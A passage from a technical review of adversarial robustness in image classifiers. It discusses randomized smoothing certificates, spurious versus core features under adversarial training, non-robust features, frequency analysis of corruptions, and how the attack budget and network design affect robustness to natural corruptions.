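This is the half-space formula again, since an error rate of μ = 1 − p gives −σΦ⁻¹(μ) = σΦ⁻¹(p). To prove the guarantee, Cohen and colleagues consider all base classifiers that give the right class with probability p and find the one that lets an attacker change g's answer with the smallest perturbation. That classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The half-space is therefore the worst case for a smoothed classifier, although it was the best case in the isoperimetric inequality. For a linear f, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

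The guarantee applies to g but not to f, which may still have errors very close to the image. It ensures that g's answer stays the same, but not that the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs, smoothed the networks and counted the images on which g was both correct and certified.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
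| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. The method is also slow, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Larger radii need more copies, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 even if f gets every one right. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies.

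Sutton and colleagues criticize noise-based certification because finding an error by chance can take exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is a serious problem for certifying the original network, but less serious for smoothing, where the sample size depends on the ratio of R to σ and not directly on the number of pixels.

A better base classifier makes the guarantee stronger. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that adding adversarial training improved certified robustness without changing the certification method. Adversarial training and accuracy in noise can therefore complement each other, at least for ℓ2 perturbations.

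### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Other theorists have tried to prove that adversarial examples must exist near clean images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) derives a bound linking a model's error rate to the average distance to its nearest error, but only for a simple artificial dataset. Proofs of this type usually assume that the data are spread widely through the space of possible images. Ford and colleagues avoid that assumption by applying their theorem to noise that the tester adds, whose distribution is known exactly.

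Real images seem to violate the assumption. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) found strong concentration of this kind in three image datasets. With its measurements, an earlier theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, and therefore uninformative. Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

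They then trained and attacked networks on the same pictures at several resolutions. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of vegetable seeds, the typical change per pixel value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of images fell from about 4.0 brightness levels at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400 by 400. Attacks became easier by this measure, but the total ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. A flat boundary with the same tolerance for noise at every resolution would have kept the total length constant. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures stay recognizable under stronger noise, which could partly explain the rise.

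Newer proofs cover convolutional networks with random parameters, as they are before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses inequalities related to the one above. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that errors exist at a distance proportional to the length of the image vector divided by √n, which is essentially the smallest possible, and that one gradient step finds them. The proof requires a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't grow too quickly. These results support the view that nearby errors don't require a peculiar boundary, but they don't cover the effects of training.

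### Changes unlike random noise

The theory predicts that adversarial training helps with noise. It makes no such prediction for other corruptions, and Ford and colleagues' results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images are mixed. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severities, and noise training used σ up to 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
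| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy over the five types of blur by about 7 points, but most of that gain came from glass blur. Noise training helped less there. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training. Later experiments link the losses on fog and contrast to the low spatial frequencies (broad patterns of light and dark) that these corruptions alter.

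Even linear models show why the formula can't predict such losses. Fog moves an image a long way in a particular direction, whereas noise scatters it evenly in all directions, so the effect of fog depends on how much of that movement is toward the boundary. Suppose that one model's boundary is 0.2 away from the image and fog moves the image 0.1 toward it. A second model's boundary is 1.0 away but faces a different direction, and the same fog moves the image 1.5 toward it. The second model is much more robust to both Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attacks, but only the second model misclassifies the foggy image.

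## Theory and tests of a trade-off when backgrounds change

The formula for random noise can't predict the effect of fog or a new background. Moayeri and colleagues use a different mathematical model that separates core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, such as the water around a boat. They work out when adversarial training makes a model rely more on spurious features, then test the prediction on image classifiers.

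### Core and spurious features in linear regression

The data follow a simple rule, in which a number Y depends on a list of features X:

Y = ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ + W

Here ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ is a sum of the features weighted by θ_opt, and W is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w. The features are also Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ. Only core features have nonzero weights in θ_opt. Spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core features are known. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimize average squared error. Given enough data, it finds θ_opt, which gives the spurious features zero weight.

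In adversarial training, an attacker can add any change δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε before the model makes its prediction. Because the prediction is a weighted sum, the attacker can shift it by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The meaning of ‖θ‖_q depends on the budget:

| Attacker's budget | What ‖θ‖_q measures |
|---|---|
| ℓ1, a limit on the sum of all the changes | The largest weight, ignoring signs |
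| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of the squared weights |
| ℓ∞ | The sum of the weights, ignoring signs |

The attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so an error of size |e| grows to |e| + ε‖θ‖_q. Before the attack, the errors follow a bell curve with variance

σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_opt) + σ_w²

and their average size is c₁σ_θ, where c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Squaring |e| + ε‖θ‖_q and taking the average gives σ_θ² + 2c₁σ_θε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q². With c₂ = 1 − c₁², or about 0.36, this rearranges into the closed form that Moayeri and colleagues prove:

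adversarial loss = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

If ε is zero, the loss is σ_θ² and θ_opt is the best choice. As ε grows, keeping the norm of the weights small matters more. The best weights are then usually not θ_opt, and they can include spurious features.

### An example with two features

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Let θ_opt be (1, 0), σ_w be 0.1 and ε be 0.5. One model uses the core feature alone, with weights (1, 0). Another shares the weight between the features, with weights (0.7, 0.3). Without an attack, the first has a squared error of 0.01. For the second, σ_θ² = 0.3² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.028. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following losses:

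| Attacker's budget | Core feature only | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| ℓ1 | 0.340 | 0.244 |
| ℓ2 | 0.340 | 0.275 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.340 | 0.412 |

Sharing the weight between the core and spurious features makes the model worse on ordinary data but better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ1 attacker does the most damage by putting the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so reducing that weight from 1 to 0.7 limits the damage. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget between the two features. The model could instead shrink its core weight without using the spurious feature, but its loss would then be at least about 0.32.

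An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full 0.5, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection. Splitting can help if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If that feature is multiplied by 3, a weight of 0.1 contributes as much to the prediction as 0.3 did before. The weights (0.7, 0.1) add up to only 0.8, and the ℓ∞ loss is 0.295, lower than with the core feature alone. The loss falls because the attacker's budget is now small relative to the scale of the spurious feature.

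A model that spreads its weight across both features becomes less accurate if the features are no longer correlated at test time. On unattacked data, the squared error of the model with weights (0.7, 0.3) then rises from 0.028 to 0.19, while the core-only model's stays at 0.01.

Moayeri and colleagues ran simulations with two core features and three spurious ones, and measured the share of the model's squared weights on the spurious features. This share grew with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For large ℓ1 budgets it leveled off at 60%, the proportion of features that were spurious, because the model weighted all features equally. A model that relied only on spurious features would also do badly, because the attacker would perturb only those features. When the researchers altered the spurious correlations at test time, models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable than models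 restricted to the core ones.

### Tests on ImageNet classifiers

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models. These were versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each attack type. Clean accuracy is a serious confounder. For ResNet-50, it falls from 75.8% after ordinary training to 56.1% at the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5% at the largest ℓ∞ budget.

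They therefore divided each model's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. This ratio was about the same for all the models on ImageNet-C, but lower for the adversarially trained models on ObjectNet. The theory predicts this pattern, because corruptions damage the object and the background alike and leave the correlation between them intact, whereas ObjectNet's photographs break it.

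But the ratio is a weak control for clean accuracy. On Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2, less accurate ordinary models also keep a smaller share of their clean accuracy. If ObjectNet behaves similarly, the ratio would fall for less accurate models even if they relied no more on backgrounds. ObjectNet also changes the object's rotation and the camera angle, as well as the background. The ImageNet-C result covers noise, blur and digital corruptions but not weather, so it omits fog, on which Ford and colleagues found large losses.

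Two tests that paste objects onto new backgrounds are more convincing. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. One version places each object on a background from another picture of its own class, and the other uses a random background. Because both versions contain pasted objects, the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much accuracy the model loses when the background no longer matches the class. The gap was 9.7% of accuracy on same-class backgrounds for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained against the largest ℓ2 attacks.

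The Waterbirds dataset consists of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, compared with half in the test set. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's existing features and trained only a new final layer to tell the two kinds of bird apart. They then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

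| Test | ℓ2-trained models with a larger gap than the ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained models with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 results are strong, especially because a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. The ℓ∞ results are close to an even split. This fits the theory, in which ℓ∞ training increases the use of spurious features only if their scale is large. But nobody measured the scale of the backgrounds, so these results are a weak test of the theory.

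A third kind of test adds noise to either the object or the background. If noise in the background lowers a model's accuracy nearly as much as noise on the object, the model relies heavily on the background. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training made models less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture, plausibly, that backgrounds have a smaller scale when there are so many classes, because a small change is enough to make a background suggest the wrong class.

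They repeated the tests on 21 more models from six other network designs and found broadly the same pattern. The exceptions again came from ℓ∞ training. Some Wide ResNet-50 models trained this way had smaller background gaps than the ordinary network. The theory explains why an ℓ∞-trained model might ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would use the feature less than an ordinarily trained model does.

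### A spurious feature that helps against attacks

If spurious features are hard for an attacker to change, adding one to the data should make even an ordinarily trained model harder to attack. To test this, Moayeri and colleagues made most CIFAR-10 images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave a minority the opposite tint. In the most skewed version of the dataset, 19 images had the usual tint for every one that didn't. They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on each version and attacked it on test images with the same mix of tints.

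Stronger correlation between tint and class raised clean accuracy, as expected from an extra clue, but it raised accuracy under attack more, by up to four times as much. Making images lighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect, as did natural backgrounds when the researchers trained and tested models on the two versions of ImageNet-9.

The size of the tint probably explains much of this. It added 0.25 to one color channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eight times RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. An attacker with that budget can't turn a red tint into a green one. The benefit also depends on the tint remaining a good clue. The test images had the same correlation as the training images, but a model that relies on tint would do worse if the colors were swapped.

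### Non-robust features

The tint experiment seems to contradict a well-known explanation of adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by small changes. People can't see these patterns, but ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that improves its accuracy.

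They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero
- f is robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker changes each image within the budget to make y·f(x) as small as possible
- f is useful but non-robust if it is useful on clean images but the attacker can make the average negative

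For example, suppose two features both average 0.5. If the attacker can lower the first by 0.1 on each image, its average falls to 0.4 and it still points to the right class. If the attacker can lower the second by 0.8, its average falls to −0.3 and it points to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues supported this account by building two kinds of training set. The first was meant to contain mainly robust features. To make each image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a chosen training image. They then gave it that training image's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly robust to attacks on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but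 had almost no robustness.

The second kind of training set looks completely mislabeled to a person. For example, a picture of a dog is altered slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, and it is then labeled "cat", although a person still sees a dog. Networks trained only on such pictures nevertheless classified ordinary, correctly labeled test images with good accuracy. The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary images. If different networks learn the same patterns, that also explains why an attack made for one network often fools another.

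Later papers dispute what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people also recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes of vulnerability, and cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that don't exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of model weights.

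### Whether the two accounts conflict

Moayeri and colleagues present their results as being in tension with the view that spurious correlations cause adversarial vulnerability, and they list Ilyas and colleagues among its supporters. But they also note that the two groups may be discussing different features, and this seems to resolve most of the disagreement. Whether a feature is spurious depends on its connection to the label. Whether it is robust depends on how easily an attacker can change it. The examples below are only illustrations:

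| | Hard to change within the budget | Easy to change within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The shape of a boat's hull | Fine detail in the hull's surface |
| Spurious | A large area of water | A faint pattern from the camera used for most of the boat pictures |

Adversarial training discourages a model from using anything in the right-hand column, but not from using the water, which is useful on the training data and hard for the attacker to remove. If the model can no longer use fine detail in the hull, it may rely more on the water. Ilyas and colleagues' account therefore gives some reason to expect the trade-off.

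The results do contradict the simpler claim that models would resist attacks if they stopped using spurious features. Stopping a model from using the faint camera pattern might help, but stopping it from using the water could make it easier to attack. Conversely, a model made robust to attacks may still use spurious features to recognize objects.

### Limits of the theory and later work

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two main limits of their theorem. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which suits backgrounds but not a spurious feature like color that is part of the object itself. It also describes the objective of adversarial training with unlimited data, not what happens with a finite training set.

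In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied classification instead of regression and found conditions under which the trade-off reverses. Their model has one core and one spurious feature, and each can be easy or hard to use for separating the classes. To keep the mathematics manageable, they replaced adversarial training with two stages. They trained a linear classifier and used it to attack the training data once, then trained a second classifier on the attacked data.

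When the spurious feature was easier to use and strongly correlated with the label, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on the training data made the second classifier worse on balanced test data. But ℓ∞ attacks could improve it if the correlation was moderate or the core feature was easier to use. Standard adversarial training of a linear classifier gave similar results. The improvement under ℓ∞ attacks may explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks had unusually small background gaps. However, Wang and colleagues used only synthetic data, because it is hard to measure how easily a real network can separate classes by their backgrounds.

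In most later tests on images, adversarially trained models handled new backgrounds badly. For *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) kept the object in each photograph and used an image generator to repaint everything else. One set of backgrounds followed a caption of the original scene, while others had vivid colors or strong textures. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on 1,000 images.

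| Training | Original | Background from caption | Colored background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.5/255 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 72.4% | 67.9% | 39.5% | 43.4% |

With backgrounds that still suited the scene, all four models kept between 92% and 95% of their original accuracy. With colored backgrounds, the ordinary model kept 90%, but the one trained at 8/255 kept only 55%. Even training with the smallest attack budget lowered accuracy on colored backgrounds by 17 points, compared with about 3 points on the original images.

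These results fit the idea that adversarially trained models depend on a familiar background, and they show a large effect for ℓ∞ training, but they probably exaggerate the difference. Malik and colleagues chose photographs that a group of ordinary networks, including ResNet-50, classified correctly, which favors the ordinary model. A vivid background may also distract a network that never relied on the original one. *ImageNet-E* (2023) similarly reports that every supposedly robust model, including adversarially trained models and models trained on images with altered styles, did worse than a plain ResNet-50 on one elaborate patterned background.

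Ordinary training has not solved the problem either. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) generated pictures with new backgrounds, descriptions and accompanying objects, and the accuracy of vision models fell by about 45% on them. They did not test adversarially trained models, and their pictures changed more than the background.

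One possible remedy is for adversarial training to treat helpful and misleading backgrounds differently. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell considerably for some classes, but hardly changed or rose for others. Their method, HICAT, therefore estimates a score g for each training image, from −1 for a misleading background to +1 for a helpful one. It runs the model on the background alone and subtracts a fraction (1 − g)/2 of the resulting class scores from the scores it uses as a training target. This removes all of the background's influence on the target when g = −1 and none of it when g = +1.

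The estimate of g is crude. It comes from comparing a classifier's confidence in the right class on the whole picture with its confidence on the background alone. If confidence is higher on the whole picture, the background counts as helpful, although a background with no effect would give the same result.

On ImageNet, HICAT reached 42.85% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 41.70% for an earlier version that always subtracted the background's full contribution. Clean accuracy rose from 65.90% to 67.12%. But Luo and colleagues' main comparisons use clean and attacked images, not objects with swapped backgrounds, so HICAT might be more robust to attacks without relying any less on misleading backgrounds. A test such as ImageNet-9 or Waterbirds could check this.

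## Experiments that train for one kind and test the other

Researchers have also tested whether training against attacks helps with noise, blur and simulated weather. The cleanest way is to train the same network twice, changing only the training method, and test both versions on attacks and on these corruptions. Any difference in scores that is larger than the usual variation between training runs must then come from the training method.

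Training still changes clean accuracy, but in these experiments that change is part of the effect, not a confounder. If adversarial training lowers a network's accuracy in fog by lowering its accuracy on everything, it has still caused the drop in fog accuracy. The main limitation is that each result applies to a particular network, attack budget and set of natural changes. Studies that chose these differently have reached opposite conclusions.

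### An average that hides gains and losses

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, ran the experiment in both directions. They merged ImageNet classes into five broad ones (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), with 10,000 images each. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ordinary images, images with ten common perturbations, or attacked images. They reached the same conclusions with ResNet-50 networks.

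The robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 83%, so its average score of 0.85 on the common perturbations means it classified about 71% of those images correctly.

Training on the ten perturbations raised that average to 0.97, but the score under a white-box PGD attack only went from 0.00 to 0.01. Training on PGD attacks raised the PGD score to 0.42 and left the average on common perturbations at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Their own scores for each perturbation suggest otherwise:

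| Perturbation | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Hidden parts | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Color change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Lower contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 |

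PGD training had large effects that happened to cancel out in the average, which also depends on how many perturbations of each type are in the set. Laugros and colleagues kept only one type of noise and one type of blur because they had found that training on one type also helped with the others. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four of blur. Weighting the table's noise result by three and its blur result by four would turn the unchanged average into a gain of about 0.05.

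The finding that training on common perturbations doesn't protect against attacks is better supported. The attacks were fairly weak (FGSM, PGD and versions of both that aim at the lowest-scoring class), but they still broke the perturbation-trained network almost completely, so stronger attacks wouldn't change the conclusion. A score of zero can hide a small improvement, but the researchers also used attacks made for a different network, which were less effective. The ordinary and perturbation-trained networks both scored 0.73 on the PGD attacks made this way, so perturbation training didn't help even where an improvement could have shown.

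The weak attacks make the adversarially trained networks look more robust than they are. A network trained on FGSM attacks scored 0.62 under FGSM but only 0.27 under PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower the PGD score further.

In a more recent controlled experiment, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed an internal layer of a Vision Transformer in steps. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% along with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed uniformly low. The paper treats this as evidence that vulnerability to attacks isn't just due to a lack of capacity. That may be right, but adversarial robustness was again too low at the start to fall much, whether or not capacity affects it.

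Dividing by clean accuracy can also mislead. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, trained four small network designs in the same way on seven medical datasets. One design, ABMIL, kept the largest share of its clean performance on corrupted images (96%), partly because its clean performance was lower to begin with. Its average rank by actual performance on those images was third of four. ABMIL had the best average rank under PGD, so the order of the designs also depended on the test.

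### The Fourier account

The gains on noise and blur and the losses on contrast and brightness follow a pattern that Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tried to explain. They used the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. Their method has three steps:

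1. Find which frequencies each corruption changes. They subtracted the original image from the corrupted one, applied the Fourier transform to the difference and averaged the strength of each frequency over the test set.
2. Find which frequencies each network is sensitive to. They added one wave at a time to the test images, always with the same ℓ2 norm, and recorded the error rate for each frequency.
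3. Compare the two. If a network is sensitive to the frequencies that a corruption changes, it should do badly on that corruption.

The second step changes the image x to x + r·v·U, where U is a single wave with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v is the size of the change (4 on CIFAR-10) and r is randomly +1 or −1. A heat map of the error rate at every frequency shows which frequencies the network is weak against.

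Fog and contrast changes were concentrated in low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it contains much more high-frequency energy than a photograph does. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made it much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. With noise added only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

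They also tested the explanation more directly by training a network behind a filter that removes high frequencies. This network was trained without attacks or added noise, but it showed the same pattern, with better accuracy on noise and blur and worse accuracy on fog and contrast. This is good evidence that relying on low frequencies can cause the trade-off by itself.

The table shows some of their results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Here the reference model for mCE is the ordinary network, not AlexNet.

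| Training | Average accuracy | mCE | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Fog | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 100% | 54% | 57% | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| Noise | 83% | 98% | 83% | 80% | 72% | 92% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 108% | 69% | 80% | 73% | 87% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 86% | 64% | 86% | 76% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

Adversarial training improved average accuracy by 4 points but worsened mCE by 8 points, because mCE compares errors as ratios. Under brightness changes, the error rate rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6. Under impulse noise, it fell from 46% to 31%, which is a larger change in points but a smaller one as a ratio (0.67). Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether adversarial training helps against corruptions if one reports accuracy and the other reports mCE.

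Yin and colleagues trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations because the test also includes them. Accuracy improved on every corruption except pixelation, so the trade-off between high and low frequencies is not inevitable, at least for robustness to corruptions.

The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that matches fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones, because photographs contain most of their information at low frequencies. The noise also lacked fog's smooth structure, so matching the frequencies may not have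 been enough. More generally, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that large-scale evaluations have contradicted several attempts to explain robustness by a network's bias toward one kind of feature.

Attacks can also use low frequencies. PGD attacks on the ordinary network contained more high-frequency energy than photographs do, but those on the adversarially trained network were concentrated in low frequencies. Removing fine detail, as JPEG compression does, is therefore a poor defense. The pattern also varies between datasets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that attacks on an ordinary ImageNet Transformer relied less on high frequencies than attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but more on middle frequencies than attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet Transformer.

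### The size of the training budget

Many of the studies that found no benefit from adversarial training used published models, which their developers had trained to do well under attack at standard budgets. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead chose the budget that worked best on corruptions. Their ResNet-18 had an accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images of 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 82.7% at a budget of 1/255. The smaller budget reduced clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

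They also trained networks with a range of ℓ2 budgets. The table shows how differently the corruptions responded:

| Corruption | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
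| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on most corruptions rises and then falls as the budget grows, but even the smallest budget lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. Tuning the budget can therefore greatly improve average accuracy, but it doesn't remove the trade-off that Yin and colleagues described.

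A budget of 0.1 gave the best average, although most of the corruptions move an image by an ℓ2 distance of 1 to 13. Kireev and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to Ford and colleagues' result for Gaussian noise, in which moving the decision boundary away from clean images also helps with much larger random changes. They acknowledge that real corruptions are more varied than noise.

Adversarial training also avoids a problem with simple noise training. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of one fixed strength to every training image, the network did best at about that strength and worse on weaker and stronger noise. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 80.5%. Leaving half of each batch clean and using stronger noise raised this to 85.0%, slightly higher than adversarial training's 83.4%. But the test includes Gaussian noise, which gives noise training an advantage.

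On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, the benefit nearly disappeared. The best ℓ2 budget raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%, and the best ℓ∞ budget raised it to 47.7%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions, stayed at 33.2% with both. The large gains on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training helps with bigger photographs or with natural distribution shifts.

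### How the budget, norm and corruptions change the verdict

Grouping the corruptions in Kireev and colleagues' results shows how two studies of the same network could disagree. These are averages of their published accuracies for each corruption:

| Corruptions in the test | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| The three types of noise | 52.9% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
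| The other 12 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 78.5% |

At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training helps on average whether or not the test includes noise, although noise accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. At 0.5, the budget of RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard, it helps by almost 5 points on average across all 15 corruptions but hurts slightly across the 12 that aren't noise. The loss is larger on the weather corruptions alone.

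The choice of norm matters less here if the researcher tunes the budget for each. On CIFAR-10, the best ℓ2 training beat the best ℓ∞ training by only 0.7 points. But the same budget allows different amounts of change under the two norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.22. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 1.74, well above the ℓ2 budget of 1 at which the average gain had already disappeared.

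These factors don't explain every disagreement. Ford and colleagues found that a network trained with the standard ℓ∞ budget did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary one, while Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained with the same budget did slightly worse. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and other training settings.

Smaller budgets may matter for spurious features too. Wang and colleagues identified cases in theory where adversarial training makes a model rely less on such features, and they deliberately studied smaller budgets than Moayeri and colleagues had.

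### Network design and training recipe

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tested whether the effect of adversarial training depends on the network. Their benchmark, RobustART, compares 49 network designs trained on ImageNet with settings as similar as possible. For several of these designs, they also switched individual training techniques on or off while keeping everything else the same. They tested the networks on attacks, on natural changes such as those in ImageNet-C, and on what they call system noise, meaning small differences between programs that decode or resize images.

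With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, adversarial training made convolutional networks much more robust to attacks but worse on ImageNet-C and system noise. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8%. The Transformer ViT-B/16 lost much less clean accuracy, from 66.6% to 60.1%, and improved slightly on ImageNet-C and system noise. ViT-B was also an exception to the usual loss of natural robustness in ARES-Bench.

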